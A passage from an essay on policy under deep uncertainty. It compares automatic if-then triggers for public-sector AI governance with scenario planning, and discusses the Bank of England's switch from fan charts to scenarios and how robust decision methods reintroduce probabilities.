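Xavier (2026), by contrast, favors automatic responses. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, he proposes "if-then" triggers for courts, ministries and other public bodies that use AI. A certain capability, pattern of incidents or sign of misuse would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. He also wants institutions to review their arrangements every three or six months. He hasn't tested the framework.

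I think the two proposals conflict less than they seem to. If a tax office suspends an AI tool after a set number of serious errors, it can switch the tool back on next month without needing another organisation to agree. An automatic rule is useful there because it stops managers from explaining away each incident. A national pause on AI development is expensive, hard to reverse and partly dependent on other countries. Few governments would let a benchmark score start one, and an agreed date for a meeting is better than an automatic rule that everyone expects a government to ignore.

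AI companies already make if-then commitments. Their safety frameworks tie stronger safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities, so a company has to notice when a capability arrives but doesn't have to predict when it will. Xavier reports that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks became more structured during 2025 and 2026, but there is little evidence on how well they work in practice. They are often voluntary and differ in what they cover, where they set thresholds and whether anyone can enforce them.

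A government can't yet rely on these commitments the way a Dutch planner relies on a gauge in the IJsselmeer. Anyone can read a water level, but the companies themselves are best placed to know how much of their research is done by AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may not want to measure or share this if its competitors don't, and they suggest industry agreements or government-run arrangements for sharing information. Without something like that, outsiders would have to take the company's word that the condition in its commitment hadn't been met.

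Conditional trees can help officials choose which signs to watch, since McCaslin and colleagues looked for the events that would most change an expert's mind. But an informative event isn't necessarily a good trigger for action. If AI killed a million people, officials would learn a lot about the remaining risk, and by then it would be much too late to start preparing.

### The Bank of England tries scenarios

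The Bank of England has moved in the direction that scenario planners recommend. It used to present its outlook for growth and inflation mainly as fan charts. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* explains that these charts showed the most likely path with a fan of probabilities around it. That path assumed that British interest rates would follow the course markets expected, or stay constant. The fan chart was therefore a forecast conditional on interest rates, which the Bank itself sets.

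In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He told the Bank to scrap the charts, which he said had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention. He also wanted it to put less emphasis on the central forecast and regularly publish alternative scenarios. He argued that scenarios would give the public useful information about why the Bank had chosen a policy and how well that policy would hold up if the Bank had misjudged the economy, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*.

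The Bank made its worst recent forecasting error in August 2021, when it underestimated the inflation that Britain would have by the end of 2022. Alan Taylor, who sits on the committee that sets interest rates, attributes part of the error to wrong assumptions in his speech *Central reservations*. Energy prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and government budgets did not move as the forecast had assumed. A fan chart drawn around one set of assumptions doesn't show readers what would happen if those assumptions turned out to be wrong.

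In April 2026, with the Iran war making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios, Reuters (2026) reported. In the mildest, oil and gas prices follow the path implied by futures markets, households cut spending, and inflation peaks slightly above 3.5% in late 2026, then falls to just under 2%.

There is little evidence so far about the effects of the Bank of England's scenarios. The committee voted 8–1 to keep interest rates at 3.75%. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026), a broker's note from the next day, reports that traders cut the number of rate rises they expected by the end of the year from 3 to 2.6, and their estimate of the chance of a June rise from 70% to about 60%. The effect of the scenarios can't be separated from that of the vote, the war and everything else the Bank said. But traders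 kept using probabilities after the Bank published scenarios, as Schneider predicted users of climate scenarios would.

Bank of England staff did something similar in *Making scenarios add up*, combining the April scenarios and comparing the result with several probability distributions. One came from a survey in which British firms gave probabilities for future inflation, and the combined scenarios covered much of the range of risks that the firms saw. So the Bank uses scenarios to explain its decisions, but it still uses probabilities to check that the scenarios haven't missed anything likely. The firms' answers also suggest that Bernanke's complaint about public attention applies more to the charts than to probabilities in general.

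It is much harder to tell whether the Bank now makes better decisions. Answering that would take years of decisions, and no one can observe what the Bank would have decided if it had kept using fan charts.

### Probabilities by the back door

Critics of these methods can object that choosing which futures to test reintroduces unstated probabilities. The Californian agency preferred a plan that failed in 25 of 200 futures to one that failed in nearly 120. Picking the plan with the fewest failures treats all 200 futures as equally likely, as some users treated the IPCC's scenarios. Including more dry futures would therefore have changed the counts without any new information about the climate.

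Regret involves no counting, but it is at least as sensitive to the list of futures. Suppose someone adds a third future to the invented table, in which AI arrives so suddenly that no trigger occurs in time. Full preparation costs 10, waiting costs 100 and staged preparation costs 90. The largest regret from staged preparation then rises from 15 to 80, while the largest from full preparation stays at 40, so full preparation becomes the better choice. The choice of policy therefore depends on whether the sudden future is included. Whoever decides that must also be judging how likely it is, since people leave out futures they consider too unlikely, such as one in which an asteroid strikes first.

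Supporters of robust decision making can accept most of this. Lempert and colleagues themselves say that choosing a few scenarios to stand for many futures can look arbitrary or biased. They propose running hundreds or thousands of futures, including unlikely ones, and leaving the probabilities until the end, where everybody can see and debate them.

Suppose the minister in the invented case gives slow arrival a 50% chance and sudden arrival a chance of w. Fast arrival with some warning then has a chance of 0.5 − w.

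Prepare in stages = 25(0.5 − w) + 10 × 0.5 + 90w = 17.5 + 65w

Prepare fully now = 10(0.5 − w) + 40 × 0.5 + 10w = 25

Staged preparation has the lower expected loss as long as w, the chance of sudden arrival, is below about 11.5%. The minister began with a vague worry about sudden arrival, and her advisers can now debate whether its chance is above or below that threshold. They may still disagree, but the answer decides the policy.

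*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) provides a more formal way to check a set of scenarios. It measures how well the set agrees with a reference forecast, finds the scenario weights that best match that forecast, and allows for futures the set leaves out. This works well for inflation, because many forecasts with long records can serve as the reference. An official who applied it to CFG's ten endings would have to choose an AI timeline as the reference, and the choice between LEAP's and Kokotajlo's would largely determine the weights.

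Neither method deals with events that nobody thought of. Derbyshire (2025) argues in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that surprises can go far beyond what anyone could have imagined from what was known beforehand, and that standard risk analysis directs attention away from them because they are so hard to support with evidence. A computer model with thousands of futures varies only the quantities its builders included. The Dutch planners' last kind of response, starting again when the plan's assumptions have clearly failed, is useful here because officials can agree to it without naming the surprise.
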